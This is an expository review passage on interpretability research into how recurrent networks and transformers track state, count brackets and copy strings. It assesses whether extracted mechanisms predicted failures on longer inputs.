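Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that an extracted automaton may be an artifact of how researchers divide up the hidden states. Two hidden states count as the same automaton state only if they lead to the same outputs for all future inputs. Closeness doesn't guarantee this, because some systems drive nearby points apart exponentially.

One of Kolen's illustrations is the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Suppose an observer records only whether the number is in the lower, middle or upper third. Starting values of 0.2 and 0.201 give identical records for six steps. On the seventh step the values are 0.6 and 0.728, which fall in different thirds. Starting values a thousand times closer together would delay the split by only about ten steps, so no finite division solves the problem.

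Kolen also showed that nearby states can separate in a recurrent network with three hidden numbers and no input. A thousand starting points, all within 0.01 of a common center, gave the same output at first. By the seventeenth step some gave one output and some the other, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the full range of states the network visits. An extraction program would treat the starting points as one state with several possible successors and no input to determine which one follows.

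The number of regions can change the type of language an observer finds. Kolen imagines a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer who records at regular intervals whether the dot is on the left or the right gets runs of r's followed by runs of l's, with lengths that differ by at most one. The sequences from wheels turning at many different speeds form a context-free language, a type that includes nested brackets. If the observer divides the wheel into three regions instead of two, the sequences form a context-sensitive language, a more complex type.

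This matters less when each cluster pulls nearby states towards it, because small differences then disappear and the exact boundaries are unimportant. The networks from which Giles and colleagues extracted the same automaton at several values of *q* may have been like this. Kolen also accepts that the network's real dynamics may not matter to an engineer who wants only the automaton and will discard the network.

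Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, avoided choosing *q* in advance by using the learning algorithm L*. It has the network classify particular strings and proposes the smallest automaton that fits the classifications. They built a second automaton by dividing the network's hidden states into regions, starting with one region that contains them all.

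Whenever the two automata classify a string differently, the method runs the network on it. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L* uses the string as a counterexample to revise it. If the hidden-state automaton is wrong, one of its regions contains states that behave differently, so the method splits that region in two. The process ends when the automata agree or the method reaches a time or size limit.

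Every state and every split therefore has a concrete string to justify it, which answers the objection that the result depends on the researcher's choice of regions. Exponential divergence remains a problem, since a network like Kolen's could keep requiring new splits. Some of the extracted automata grew to more than 30,000 states. Weiss and colleagues also acknowledge that agreement between the two automata doesn't guarantee that either matches the network.

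The method is meant to reproduce the network, including its mistakes. Weiss and colleagues applied it to networks with 100% accuracy on both training and test data, and it found strings that some of them misclassified, showing that those networks had not learned the intended language. Each of these counterexamples is an observation rather than a prediction, because the method had to run the network to confirm it. The finished automaton does predict how the network will classify strings that the method never tried, and Weiss and colleagues report that even automata from runs that hit the limit generalized well to their networks.

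### Programs and proofs

Extracting an automaton from a network doesn't prove that the network will follow it on longer strings. This is easier to prove for a network built by hand. In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), Omlin and Giles proved that a simple procedure can turn any finite-state automaton into a recurrent network that classifies strings of every length correctly, provided the weights are large enough for the number of states. After each symbol, the network pushes every hidden unit's value back towards high or low. Small errors therefore fade instead of accumulating, so the arithmetic doesn't need to be exact.

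In *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, Merrill (2019) used a related idea to work out what whole classes of network can do. He multiplied all of a network's weights by a number that grows without limit, which forces each hidden number in a simple recurrent network to −1 or 1. With *k* hidden numbers, there are at most 2ᵏ states, so the network is a finite-state automaton. GRUs also become finite-state automata, while LSTMs can also count. In this analysis, each number needs only about log *n* bits of precision for a string of length *n*.

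These theorems describe the limiting network, and Merrill warns that trained networks can learn strategies that the limit excludes. The oscillating counters described earlier are an example, because they store a count as a small distance from a fixed point. In the limit those distances would disappear, so the theorem would wrongly imply that such a network can't count.

Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to minimize the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to encode the data with its help. A weight of 0.98 takes more bits to write down than a weight of 1, so this objective discourages the nearly correct values that make counters lose part of their count at each step. The resulting networks were small enough for the researchers to follow each unit through a string and prove that the output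 is correct for strings of every length.

A proof of this kind assumes that a counter can hold any whole number exactly. A computer that stores the count as a standard 32-bit floating-point number can't add 1 to 16,777,216, because the result rounds back to the same value. The proof is about the network's equations, and it applies to the running network only until rounding interferes. That limit can be calculated in advance and is far beyond the lengths in any experiment discussed here.

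In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the conversion of recurrent networks into Python programs. Their method looks for a way to represent a network's hidden states as whole numbers or bits, tabulates how each input symbol changes them, and searches for a short formula that fits the table. The program it produced for binary addition uses the schoolbook method of carrying a bit from one column to the next.

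The method solved 32 of 62 tasks. A program that loops over its input can handle any length, so it predicts a specific output for every longer input. But the number of solved tasks shows only that the programs are correct. As with the early automata, a correct program's output may differ from the network's once the network's hidden states move away from whole numbers.

### Parallel shortcuts in transformers

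A transformer has no hidden state to carry from one symbol to the next. It could imitate a recurrent network by using one layer for each symbol, but most transformers have far fewer layers than symbols. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) showed that a transformer can track a state without using one layer per symbol.

Their construction combines changes of state instead of computing the states in order. Each symbol acts as a function that maps every possible current state to a next state. The first layer can combine the functions for neighboring pairs of symbols, and the next can combine those results into functions for groups of four. The number of symbols covered doubles with each layer, so a string of *T* symbols needs about log₂ *T* layers. Forty symbols need six layers and 128 need seven. The construction assumes that numerical precision also grows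 with the logarithm of the length.

Some automata allow an even shallower shortcut. A single layer can find whether a string contains an odd number of ones by using attention to count them all at once and then looking up whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues proved that a fixed number of layers is enough for every automaton that can be built from counters of this kind and simple memory units. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that the layers needed for such components add up when one component depends on another. Some automata can't be broken down in this way, including the one that tracks the order of five objects as they are rearranged in any way. No fixed number of layers can simulate these automata at every string length unless two classes of computation that researchers believe to be different are in fact the same.

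Training may not find a shortcut even when one exists. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on sequences of 100 symbols. Seven layers are enough in theory to track five objects through 100 reorderings, but with eight layers the best of 20 runs reached only 51.8% accuracy. The best run didn't pass 99% until the transformers had 13 layers.

A transformer that uses the counting shortcut might fail on counts it never saw in training if it has memorized whether each count is odd or even. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 40-symbol strings in which half the symbols were ones on average. They then tested them on strings of the same length, varying the proportion of ones from 5% to 95%. Accuracy fell as the proportion moved away from one half, and was lower for counts that were rarer in training.

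The failure therefore followed the expected pattern, without any change in length. However, the expectation came from a theoretical construction, and Liu and colleagues had not reverse-engineered these networks to confirm that they counted. Unexpectedly, the networks did worse on low counts than on high ones. Liu and colleagues suggested afterwards that the networks had learned to associate low counts with early positions. Training with randomly shifted positions significantly improved accuracy on low counts, which supports this explanation.

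Liu and colleagues then tested the networks on strings of up to 128 symbols. Accuracy dropped sharply beyond 40 symbols, both for this task and for brackets of two types nested up to four deep, while LSTMs made no errors. The drop occurred partly because the longer strings included positions that were absent from training. When they added a random number between 0 and 400 to all the positions in each training batch, training covered every position in the test. The networks then did much better on longer strings but still made errors. Removing the positional encoding had a similar effect.

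New positions and new counts could both contribute to the errors, as a rough calculation shows. A training string can't contain more than 40 ones. In a longer string with equal numbers of ones and zeros, the count reaches 40 at about symbol 80. Between symbols 41 and 80, the positions are new but most of the counts are not, although higher counts were rare in training. After that, both are new. Shifting the positions solves only the position problem, which fits the partial improvement. Liu and colleagues don't break down the errors by position and count, so attributing them to both causes remains a conjecture.

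Liu and colleagues changed the mechanism by having the transformer output the state after every symbol and encouraging its attention to favor recent positions. The transformer then worked step by step, like a recurrent network, and stayed accurate at all the lengths and proportions they tested. Outputting the states without the preference for recent positions did not improve accuracy on longer strings, presumably because the network could still compute its answers without using those states. These results support the claim that the parallel shortcut caused the failures, but working step by step is slower than using the shortcut.

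### Two ways to compose permutations

Liu and colleagues could interpret only a few simple networks. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) went further, using the task of tracking objects through a series of reorderings, or permutations. Three objects can be ordered in six ways, and five in 120. Li and colleagues trained transformers, most of them language models already trained on text, to give the current order after each permutation in a sequence of 100.

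They found two mechanisms. The associative algorithm is the doubling shortcut described above. With eight permutations, the last position holds:

- after one layer, the combined effect of permutations 7 and 8
- after two layers, the combined effect of permutations 5 to 8
- after three layers, the combined effect of all eight

At each layer, a position combines its own result with the one stored 1, 2, 4 or more places earlier. Doubling the sequence length requires one more layer.

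The parity-associative algorithm first does a simpler calculation to find whether the final order is an odd or even permutation of the starting order. A permutation is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps, however the swaps are chosen, and even otherwise. The network counts the odd permutations so far, and the final order is an odd permutation only if that count is odd. This step rules out half the possible answers, and the number of layers it needs doesn't grow with sequence length. The network then uses the doubling method to choose among the remaining answers, so the whole algorithm still needs more layers for longer sequences.

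Li and colleagues distinguished the mechanisms partly by activation patching. They changed the first permutation in a sequence, which changed the network's answer, then copied in activations from the original run to see which ones restored the original answer. In networks with the associative algorithm, the part of the sequence that they had to restore grew exponentially from layer to layer. In the other networks, restoring some middle-layer activations recovered part of the answer but not its parity.

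They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the state from the activations. In networks with the parity-associative algorithm, the probes could read the parity in early layers, well before the full state. These networks also had attention heads that focused on odd permutations. With three objects, the clearest such head gave odd permutations significantly more attention at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In the network that used the associative algorithm, no head did so at more than 4% of the lengths.

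Li and colleagues describe these patterns as necessary but not sufficient evidence for each algorithm. The parity-associative account also leaves out how the network combines the information that remains once the parity is known. Different training runs seemed to represent that information differently.

Neither algorithm, as described, predicts the length at which a trained network fails. Seven layers can combine 128 permutations, so a network that followed the associative algorithm exactly could go from 100 permutations to 128 without any new operation. With the 12 layers of the study's main model, it could in principle reach 4,096. The trained networks were accurate only up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly.

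The mechanism was more informative about the kind of error. For each network, Li and colleagues found the length at which accuracy fell below 98%, both for the full answer and for its parity. The two lengths were the same with the associative algorithm, but with the parity-associative algorithm, parity stayed above 98% up to a greater length than the full answer did. Between those two lengths, a network tracking three objects that gave a wrong answer would usually choose one of the two wrong orders with the correct parity rather than one of the three with the wrong parity.

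A mechanism that computes parity separately would naturally produce this specific pattern. The counting failures in Liu and colleagues' networks would suggest a different one, because parity failed there, while here the calculation that fills in the rest of the answer was weaker. Li and colleagues present the pattern as a finding, not as a test of a forecast, and they don't report how many networks they checked.

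They also found that networks with the associative algorithm were generally more accurate on longer sequences. The evidence for this is partly circular, because in their later experiments they classified networks by how accuracy changed with length instead of using patching and probes to identify the mechanism. The labels in those experiments therefore can't count as predictions of accuracy on longer sequences.

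The circularity also affects their most suggestive result. They trained five networks on the first 10 permutations of each sequence, then the first 25, 50 and 100. They expected this to favor the associative algorithm, because parity seemed less useful on short sequences, but only two networks learned it and three learned the other. After training on 25 permutations, all five networks were perfect at that length, but only the two associative ones could already handle 50. Patching the networks at this stage, before testing them on 50, would have shown whether that difference could be predicted from the mechanism.

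## Counting brackets by averaging over the context

A transformer can count brackets with an attention head that averages over all the text so far. The average rises with the number of brackets but falls as the text gets longer, so the network has to adjust for length. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, analyzed a transformer that doesn't make this adjustment. They used its mechanism to predict that two kinds of text would cause errors, and both predictions were correct.

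The network is a language model for Python code. During training, Gao and colleagues forced most of its weights to zero, so that each component connects to only a few others and is easier to trace. The released version has about 0.4 billion parameters, according to OpenAI's model card, *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*.

In this task, the network must choose between one closing bracket and two at the end of a list. One is correct for a flat list such as [1, 2], and two for a nested list such as [[1, 2], [3, 4]]. The double bracket is a single token, so the network makes the choice in one step.

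### Detecting, averaging and thresholding

A transformer keeps a vector for each position, and each entry in that vector is called a channel. An attention head scores an earlier token by taking the product of a query from the current position and a key from the earlier one. The information it gathers from that token is called the value.

The circuit works in three steps:

1. **Detecting.** The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three channels. A head in layer 2 combines them into one value, which is high at opening brackets.
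2. **Averaging.** This head's queries are close to zero and its keys are the same at every position, so all tokens get nearly equal scores. Softmax therefore gives each of *n* tokens a weight of about 1/*n*, and the head outputs the average of the detector over the text. It writes this average to a channel that Gao and colleagues interpret as the depth of the list.
3. **Thresholding.** A head in layer 4 uses the average as its query. This head has a strong attention sink, a learned constant in the softmax that absorbs attention without supplying any information. In a flat list the query is small, so the sink absorbs nearly all the attention and the head outputs almost nothing. In a nested list the query is large enough for the tokens to outweigh the sink, and the head raises the score of the double bracket.

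The third step turns a continuous quantity into something close to a yes-or-no answer. If only one token competes with the sink, and their scores are *x* and *s*, the token's weight is

e*ˣ* / (e*ˣ* + e*ˢ*)

This is 2% when *x* is four below *s* and 98% when it is four above.

### Isolating and checking the circuit

To find the circuit, Gao and colleagues fixed parts of the network at their average activation over the training data, which removes any information those parts carry about the current text. They used an optimization procedure to search for the smallest set of working parts that could still do the task to a chosen standard. They then removed leftover parts by hand and checked their descriptions by altering individual activations. Each circuit took them about one working day.

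The simplified circuit has only seven nodes (individual neurons or channels) and four edges (individual nonzero weights), but its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The description also leaves out other attention channels and neurons, which have another 1,217 edges.

Some omitted parts contribute to the task, such as attention in layer 3, which also writes to the depth channel and seems to amplify the average. Gao and colleagues scaled up the layer 2 output to compensate for leaving it out. To justify this, they replaced the layer 3 contribution with a fixed multiple of the layer 2 contribution (plus a constant), which raised the loss on the training data by 0.0007 per token. Removing the layer 3 contribution raised it by 0.004, so most of what layer 3 adds is apparently a copy of the layer 2 signal.

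Across Gao and colleagues' tasks, disabling only a circuit's parts severely impaired performance. But the circuits don't fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which requires that activations with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. Gao and colleagues say they are "reasonably confident" in the three steps, and only for the kind of text used in the task.

In a later replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), a similar pruning method produced small, readable circuits that didn't match the original networks. In one circuit for choosing between "he" and "she", an attention head spread its attention evenly over the text, while the same head in the full network attended strongly to the person's name. Pruning had removed the head's queries and keys, but the circuit still worked because the head's values were near zero everywhere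 except at names.

Drori studied different tasks and disabled parts by setting them to zero, which may give less faithful circuits than setting them to their average. Even so, the example shows that pruning can create uniform attention, the central feature of the bracket circuit. Success on the original task can't rule this out, so a better test is whether the full network makes the mistakes that averaging would cause.

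### Two ways to mislead an average

Suppose the detector outputs 1 at every opening bracket and 0 at every other token. If *k* of the *n* tokens are opening brackets, the average is *k*/*n*. If the network answers "nested" whenever this average exceeds a fixed threshold *t*, it makes two kinds of error.

The first error comes from dilution. Adding numbers to a row of a nested list increases *n* but not *k*, so the average falls. Once *n* exceeds *k*/*t*, the network should classify the nested list as flat. The second error comes from distractors, such as a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment. These increase *k*, so the network can classify a flat list as nested.

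The table below uses invented numbers. The second head's score is 160 times the average, and its sink has a score of 12, so the threshold is 0.075. For simplicity, only one token competes with the sink.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Attention not taken by the sink | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.050 | 2% | Flat (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.100 | 98% | Nested (right) |
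| Longer nested list | 2 | 30 | 0.067 | 21% | Flat (wrong) |
| Still longer nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.050 | 2% | Flat (wrong) |
| Flat list after a four-token comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 24 | 0.083 | 79% | Nested (wrong) |

The nested list of 40 tokens produces exactly the same average as the flat list of 20, so no later layer could distinguish the two lists using this channel alone.

Both errors occurred in practice. Gao and colleagues put unmatched opening brackets in a code comment before a flat list, and the network predicted a double closing bracket. They also made nested lists very long, and the network predicted a single closing bracket. They report running this dilution test on the full, unpruned network, so the second error is not a product of pruning.

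The paper reports that the dilution effect "correlates exactly" with the activation of the depth channel. This links the error to the proposed cause, because most other reasons a network might do worse on long lists would not make its answers vary with that activation.

The two tests are also more informative together than separately. A network that added up opening brackets without dividing by length would get the stray bracket wrong but not the long list. A network that matched each closing bracket to its partner would have no particular reason to mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Averaging predicts both errors, with the network overestimating the depth of nesting when there is a stray bracket and underestimating it when the list is long.

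Dilution also affected similarly capable dense transformers, the ordinary kind in which most weights are not zero. Gao and colleagues conclude that the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse networks. Nobody traced the dense networks' mechanism for this task, so it's unknown whether they contain the same circuit. Sparse and dense networks tended to find the same tokens difficult throughout the training data, so they may share weaknesses for reasons other than a common circuit. Still, analyzing one network helped predict an error in others.

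### How precise the predictions were

Gao and colleagues present both errors as consequences of the circuit and say they used it to find the dilution example. By their account, these were advance predictions, although they don't separately document the order of events. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), describes its explanations of more complicated behaviors as partial but "predictive of model behavior".

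The predictions for the bracket circuit gave the direction of each error, but not the length at which the network would start to mistake a nested list for a flat one. The paper's discussion does not include how many lists the researchers tried or how often the network failed.

The inputs may also not be strictly out of domain. The misleading texts differed from the examples used to find the circuit, but they may still have resembled some of the training data. The network learned from a wide range of Python code, mostly in windows of up to 256 tokens, and that code may have included long lists and brackets in comments.

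A simple version of the mechanism makes a sharper prediction that Gao and colleagues don't report testing. With one opening bracket in a flat list and two in a nested one, a fixed threshold *t* gives both answers correctly only when

1/*t* < *n* < 2/*t*

In the invented example, the circuit works only on texts between 14 and 26 tokens long. It classifies nested lists as flat in longer texts and flat lists as nested in shorter ones. The upper limit is only about twice the lower one, so if the real circuit were this simple, it would work over a surprisingly narrow range of lengths.

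The real limits depend on details that the three-step description leaves out. The averaging head may have a sink, since Gao and colleagues gave every head in this network a learnable one. Its output would then be *k*/(*n* + *c*), where *c* reflects the strength of the sink. With the same threshold, this lowers both limits by *c* tokens, so long nested lists would fail sooner. A suitably lower threshold would widen the range. For example, a threshold of 1/*c* would give the right answers for all texts shorter than *c* tokens. The second head's threshold may shift too. If all *n* tokens have the same key, their attention weights add up against the sink's, so the score they need falls by ln 2, or about 0.7, each time the text doubles in length.

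It is also unclear what closing brackets do, because the description covers only a detector for opening brackets. If only opening brackets count, lists that have already closed should mislead the network as much as unmatched brackets do. Adding rows to a nested list should also cause little dilution, because each row brings another opening bracket. However, Gao and colleagues specify unmatched brackets for the distractor test. They also say that one node in the circuit has different values outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. The node's values would be easier to explain if closing brackets lowered the average.

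The weights are public, so someone could measure these quantities and calculate the length at which the network should fail on a given list. Another demanding test would combine the two errors. In the invented example, putting a four-token comment with two stray brackets before the 40-token nested list raises the average from 0.05 to 0.09, so the network should answer correctly again. Few other explanations would predict that adding a distractor would correct the answer.

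### Comparing brackets with the start token

A network can average in the same way without length causing errors if it compares the average with something that shrinks at the same rate. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote trained transformers as short programs and found an example.

A one-layer transformer was trained on balanced strings of up to 50 symbols, with one type of bracket nested at most four deep. At each position it had to predict which symbols could come next. It made no errors on test strings of up to 100 symbols, and was right at every position in 98.3% of test strings of 101 to 150 symbols.

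The extracted program has four lines. The first averages over all tokens so far, which gives the shares that are opening brackets, closing brackets and the start token, a special symbol that appears once at the beginning of every string. The second line applies a function to these shares, and the last two convert the result into predictions. Huang and colleagues summarize the rules as follows:

- An opening bracket is allowed if the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets is less than four times the number of start tokens.
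- A closing bracket is allowed if there are more opening than closing brackets.
- The string may end if the two numbers are equal.

The program has only shares, not counts, but comparing shares gives the same results as comparing counts. One of the *n* tokens is the start token, so its share is 1/*n*, which encodes the length. If *d* brackets are still open, the opening share exceeds the closing share by *d*/*n*. The first rule tests whether *d*/*n* is less than 4/*n*, which is true exactly when *d* is less than 4.

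Suppose three brackets are open. After 20 tokens the program compares 0.15 with 0.20, and after 200 tokens it compares 0.015 with 0.020. Both times it correctly allows a fourth bracket. A fixed threshold of 0.175 would also separate three open brackets from four at 20 tokens, but at 200 tokens it would allow new brackets until 35 were open.

The comparison still becomes more sensitive to error as the string grows. The averages for three and four open brackets differ by 1/*n*, which is 0.05 at 20 tokens and 0.005 at 200. If the dividing line is halfway between them, a constant error of *e* in the function changes the answer once *n* exceeds 1/(2*e*). An error of 0.003 would not change the answer until about 167 tokens. This might explain why the trained network was slightly less accurate on its longest test strings, but Huang and colleagues don't report where in those strings it went wrong.

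Huang and colleagues extracted the program using inputs of up to 150 symbols, three times the training limit. Because the analysis already included these longer strings, the program is not an advance prediction of the network's success on them. The program and the network gave identical answers throughout 99% of random strings in that range. The rules are also an interpretation. The function in the second line came from the trained network, and the researchers worked out what it does by inspecting its output for sample inputs.

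Networks trained with other depth limits averaged in less tidy ways. The one for brackets nested up to twelve deep also checks whether opening and closing brackets balance, but a second part of its program favors ending the string when the start token has a low share, as it does in long strings. The evidence for balance weakens as 1/*n*, while this preference for ending does not. On long enough strings, the network might therefore allow an ending with one bracket still open, unless another part of the program compensates. It was right on 97.4% of strings between 101 and 150 symbols long. Looking at which symbols it wrongly allowed in the rest would be a simple way to test this prediction.

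The network for a depth limit of two gives opening and closing brackets unequal attention, so its average contains weighted shares, and later steps have to undo the weighting. Suppose they do this imperfectly, and each closing bracket counts as 1 + *m* instead of 1. After 75 matched pairs the count is wrong by 75*m*, which must stay below about one half for the answer to be right. The network made no errors on strings of up to 150 symbols, so if it worked exactly like this, *m* would be less than about 0.7%. For the answer to be right at 1,500 symbols, *m* would have to be less than 0.07%. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work by Wen and colleagues suggesting that such uneven attention may eventually cause errors on very long strings. The program could be run on such strings, but the network has only a limited number of learned position vectors, one for each position.

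## Copying, repeated tokens and untrained positions

A transformer that copies a string has to work out at each step which token comes next. It could go by position, so that the tenth token of the copy is the tenth token of the original. It could also look in the original for the token it has just written, and write the token that follows it there. This lookup doesn't depend on the length of the string, but it can pick the wrong next token when a token occurs twice.

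### A lookup program

Huang and colleagues found the lookup in a transformer with two layers and one attention head in each. They had trained it to copy strings of up to 50 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 150 numbers, with no number used twice. It copied every test string of 51 to 100 tokens correctly, and 99.1% of those with 101 to 150. The program they extracted by pruning and rewriting the network has two main steps:

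1. **Tagging.** The head in the first layer looks one position back and tags each position with the token it finds there.
2. **Matching.** The head in the second layer looks for a position whose tag equals the current token, and sends the token at that position to the output.

Researchers call the matching head an induction head, and large language models contain such heads too.

Suppose the string is F K B T M. After the first layer, the positions hold:

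| Token | start | F | K | B | T | M | separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | none | start | F | K | B | T | M |

Copying begins at the separator, where a special rule makes the matching head attend to the position tagged "start". That position holds F, so the network outputs F. F is now the current token, and the position tagged F holds K, so the network outputs K. It outputs B, T and M in the same way. After M, the matching position holds the separator, which isn't a symbol to copy, so a constant bias toward the end token stops the output.

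The matching step is the same for five tokens as for 150, which explains why the network could copy longer strings. As with the bracket programs, this explanation isn't an advance prediction, because the extraction already covered the longer strings.

Training on this task doesn't guarantee this mechanism. Another network, with four layers of four heads each, also copied strings of up to 50 tokens perfectly. But it copied only 8.3% of strings with 51 to 100 tokens and none of the longer ones, and Huang and colleagues could not extract a program that matched it.

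### What a repeated token does

In the string F K B K M, the token K occurs twice:

| Token | start | F | K | B | K | M | separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | none | start | F | K | B | K | M |

After writing F and K, the network searches for a position tagged K and matches two, one holding B and the other M. The head gives both the same score, so it returns an equal mixture of B and M.

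The network produces the wrong string whichever way the tie is broken. If it writes M, the copy ends as F K M. If it writes B, it then writes K, and the choice between B and M comes up again. By now the copy itself contains a B tagged K, so two of the three matching positions hold B. The network therefore writes B again and keeps repeating "K B" without reaching M.

Matching two tokens at a time solves this case, because "F K" is followed only by B and "B K" only by M. Huang and colleagues extracted two programs of this kind from networks trained on strings in which single tokens could repeat but pairs could not. The networks were two stages of the same training setup:

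- At the earlier stage, one score compares the current token with each position's tag, and another compares the token before it with the token two places before that position. The network adds the scores, and the right position stands out because it matches on both.
- At the later stage, the first layer combines each token with the two before it into a single joint representation, and the matching head compares these.

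Both networks copied more than 99% of strings with 101 to 150 tokens, so one could not tell from accuracy alone that the mechanism had changed. The networks might respond differently to strings with many partial matches, because the additive version gives partial matches some score. Huang and colleagues don't report testing this.

Longer matches only postpone the problem, because longer strings contain longer repeats. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, made this precise. They proved that a two-layer transformer can copy by matching runs of *n* tokens, with an error rate below the probability that some run of *n* tokens occurs twice. For random strings of length *L* over *D* symbols, that probability is less than

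*L*² / *D*ⁿ

The length is squared because every pair of positions is another chance for a repeat. The following table gives the share of random strings of 26 letters that have no repeated run, estimated in the same way. A perfect lookup would copy roughly this share correctly.

| Tokens matched | 50 letters | 200 letters | 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 94% | 34% | 0% |
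| 4 | 99.8% | 96% | 35% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 99.8% | 96% |

Each extra token in the match lets the lookup handle strings about five times as long (the square root of 26). On strings of up to 50 letters, matching four tokens is almost as good as matching five, so training does little to favor one over the other. At 1,000 letters, a network that matches four tokens copies a third of the strings, while one that matches five copies nearly all of them. Someone who knew how many tokens a network matches could therefore predict its accuracy at any string length.

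Repeats are much harder to avoid in strings made from only two symbols. A lookup would have to match about 17 symbols to copy 95% of random two-symbol strings of length 150. Huang and colleagues trained networks on random two-symbol strings, and even the best network copied none of the strings with 101 to 150 symbols.

### Testing the lookup on 1,000 tokens

Jelassi and colleagues also trained transformers with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 50 letters, then tested them on up to 1,000. A copy counted as correct only if every letter was right. All the networks learned to copy perfectly within the training domain, but their results beyond it depended heavily on the positional encoding:

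| Encoding | How the network receives positions | Copying beyond 50 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary | Rotates token vectors according to position | Worst of the four |
| ALiBi | Lowers each attention score in proportion to distance | Much better than rotary, with a gradual decline |
| None | No explicit signal | Much better than rotary, with a gradual decline |
| Hard-ALiBi | Limits some heads to the last few tokens and gives the others no position signal | Almost perfect up to 1,000 |

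Jelassi and colleagues invented Hard-ALiBi for their proof. The restricted heads collect the most recent run of tokens, and the unrestricted heads search for the same run anywhere in the string. If one restricted head averages the last three tokens and another averages the last two, then three times the first average minus twice the second equals the token two places back. With windows of several sizes, a layer can recover each recent token separately and in order.

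Jelassi and colleagues then trained networks with this encoding to test their understanding of how transformers copy. If copying works by matching runs, an encoding designed to match runs should help on long strings, and it did. They predicted success on a task where most networks fail, but they based the prediction on a hand-built construction rather than on the weights of a trained network. They tried between two and ten restricted heads and report the best version, which had six.

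Hard-ALiBi might have succeeded for another reason. The unrestricted heads receive no signal that changes with distance, so longer strings can't expose them to unfamiliar distances, whatever mechanism they use. Jelassi and colleagues also ran a more specific test, in which they replaced a run of tokens in each test string with a copy of another run from the same string. The same run then appeared twice, usually with a different token after each copy. Accuracy stayed roughly the same for repeats of up to four tokens and began to fall at five, as expected if the network matches about five tokens.

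The network's accuracy on longer strings also followed the curve for a perfect five-token lookup. Two separate measurements, one from planted repeats and the other from repeats that occur by chance, therefore give the same lookup length. However, Jelassi and colleagues already had the results on long strings when they made the comparison. If they had planted repeats in short strings first, the result would have given a numerical forecast of accuracy at 1,000 letters.

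Jelassi and colleagues also tested two recurrent networks, an LSTM and Mamba. The accuracy of both fell to zero almost immediately beyond 50 letters. They had proved that a network with a fixed-size state can't copy a random string that contains more information than the state can hold. This implies failure at some length, but it doesn't explain failure just past 50 letters. A random letter carries about 4.7 bits, so a state of a thousand 32-bit numbers could hold more than 6,000 letters. The networks probably failed because they had not learned to use their memory for longer strings.

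### Errors at ambiguous tokens

Large language models rarely make mistakes when copying text, which makes it possible to study where those mistakes begin. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They asked the models to copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens of "lorem ipsum", the mock Latin used as filler text. To create repeats, they duplicated some sentences and shuffled the words within sentences.

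They called a token ambiguous if different tokens followed it in different parts of the paragraph. An induction head alone can continue the copy correctly after an unambiguous token, so they expected errors to begin only at ambiguous ones. In every model tested, almost all errors did. In one example, the original paragraph ended with "magnam", but the copy continued with "velit", which had followed "magnam" earlier. This is the same kind of jump as in F K B K M.

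With the same prompts, even the smaller models perfectly copied passages of about 500 tokens from recent research papers, so length alone doesn't explain the errors.

This prediction is among the more informative ones in this literature because it came from the mechanism and specified where errors would start. But the strength of the result is hard to judge. Veitsman and colleagues report that a typical paragraph contained about 32 ambiguous and 40 unambiguous tokens, but these are counts of distinct tokens. An ambiguous token has to occur at least twice, so ambiguous tokens may fill well over half of the 500 positions, and some of the pattern could then arise by chance.

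The prediction also doesn't specify which ambiguous tokens will cause errors. The models copied most of them correctly, presumably by matching longer runs, and Veitsman and colleagues found no further pattern. One refinement would be to measure the longest run that precedes each token and also occurs elsewhere with a different next token, then check whether errors cluster where that run is longest.

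### When the position signals fail

A lookup can also fail on a string without repeated tokens. In Huang and colleagues' network, the tagging head uses learned position vectors to find the position just before each token. Position vectors beyond the trained range carry no information about the task, so the matching head receives the wrong tags there. An analysis of the tokens alone would wrongly predict a perfect copy, because no token repeats.

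Huang and colleagues avoided this with random position offsets during training, the remedy that also helped with state tracking.

Without the offsets, the program's tags should stay correct for originals of up to about 100 tokens. Only the tagging step uses positions, and its tags matter mainly in the original string. Since a copy follows its original, a training example with 50 tokens covers about 100 positions. An original of up to about 100 tokens would therefore stay within the trained positions, even if its copy ran past them. A real network would probably fail sooner, because it adds the position vector to the token's own embedding, and a random vector could disturb the matching as well. Huang and colleagues don't report testing this.

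Veitsman and colleagues found a related problem with rotary encoding when they trained small transformers from scratch on up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. Networks trained to copy strings without repeated tokens did not generalize perfectly, but those trained only to retrieve the token after a given one did. Applying one of these retrieval networks repeatedly produced correct copies. Transformers with rotary encoding can therefore learn a lookup that works on longer strings, although training them to copy did not reliably produce one. They did not determine whether the encoding itself or a difficulty in training caused this.

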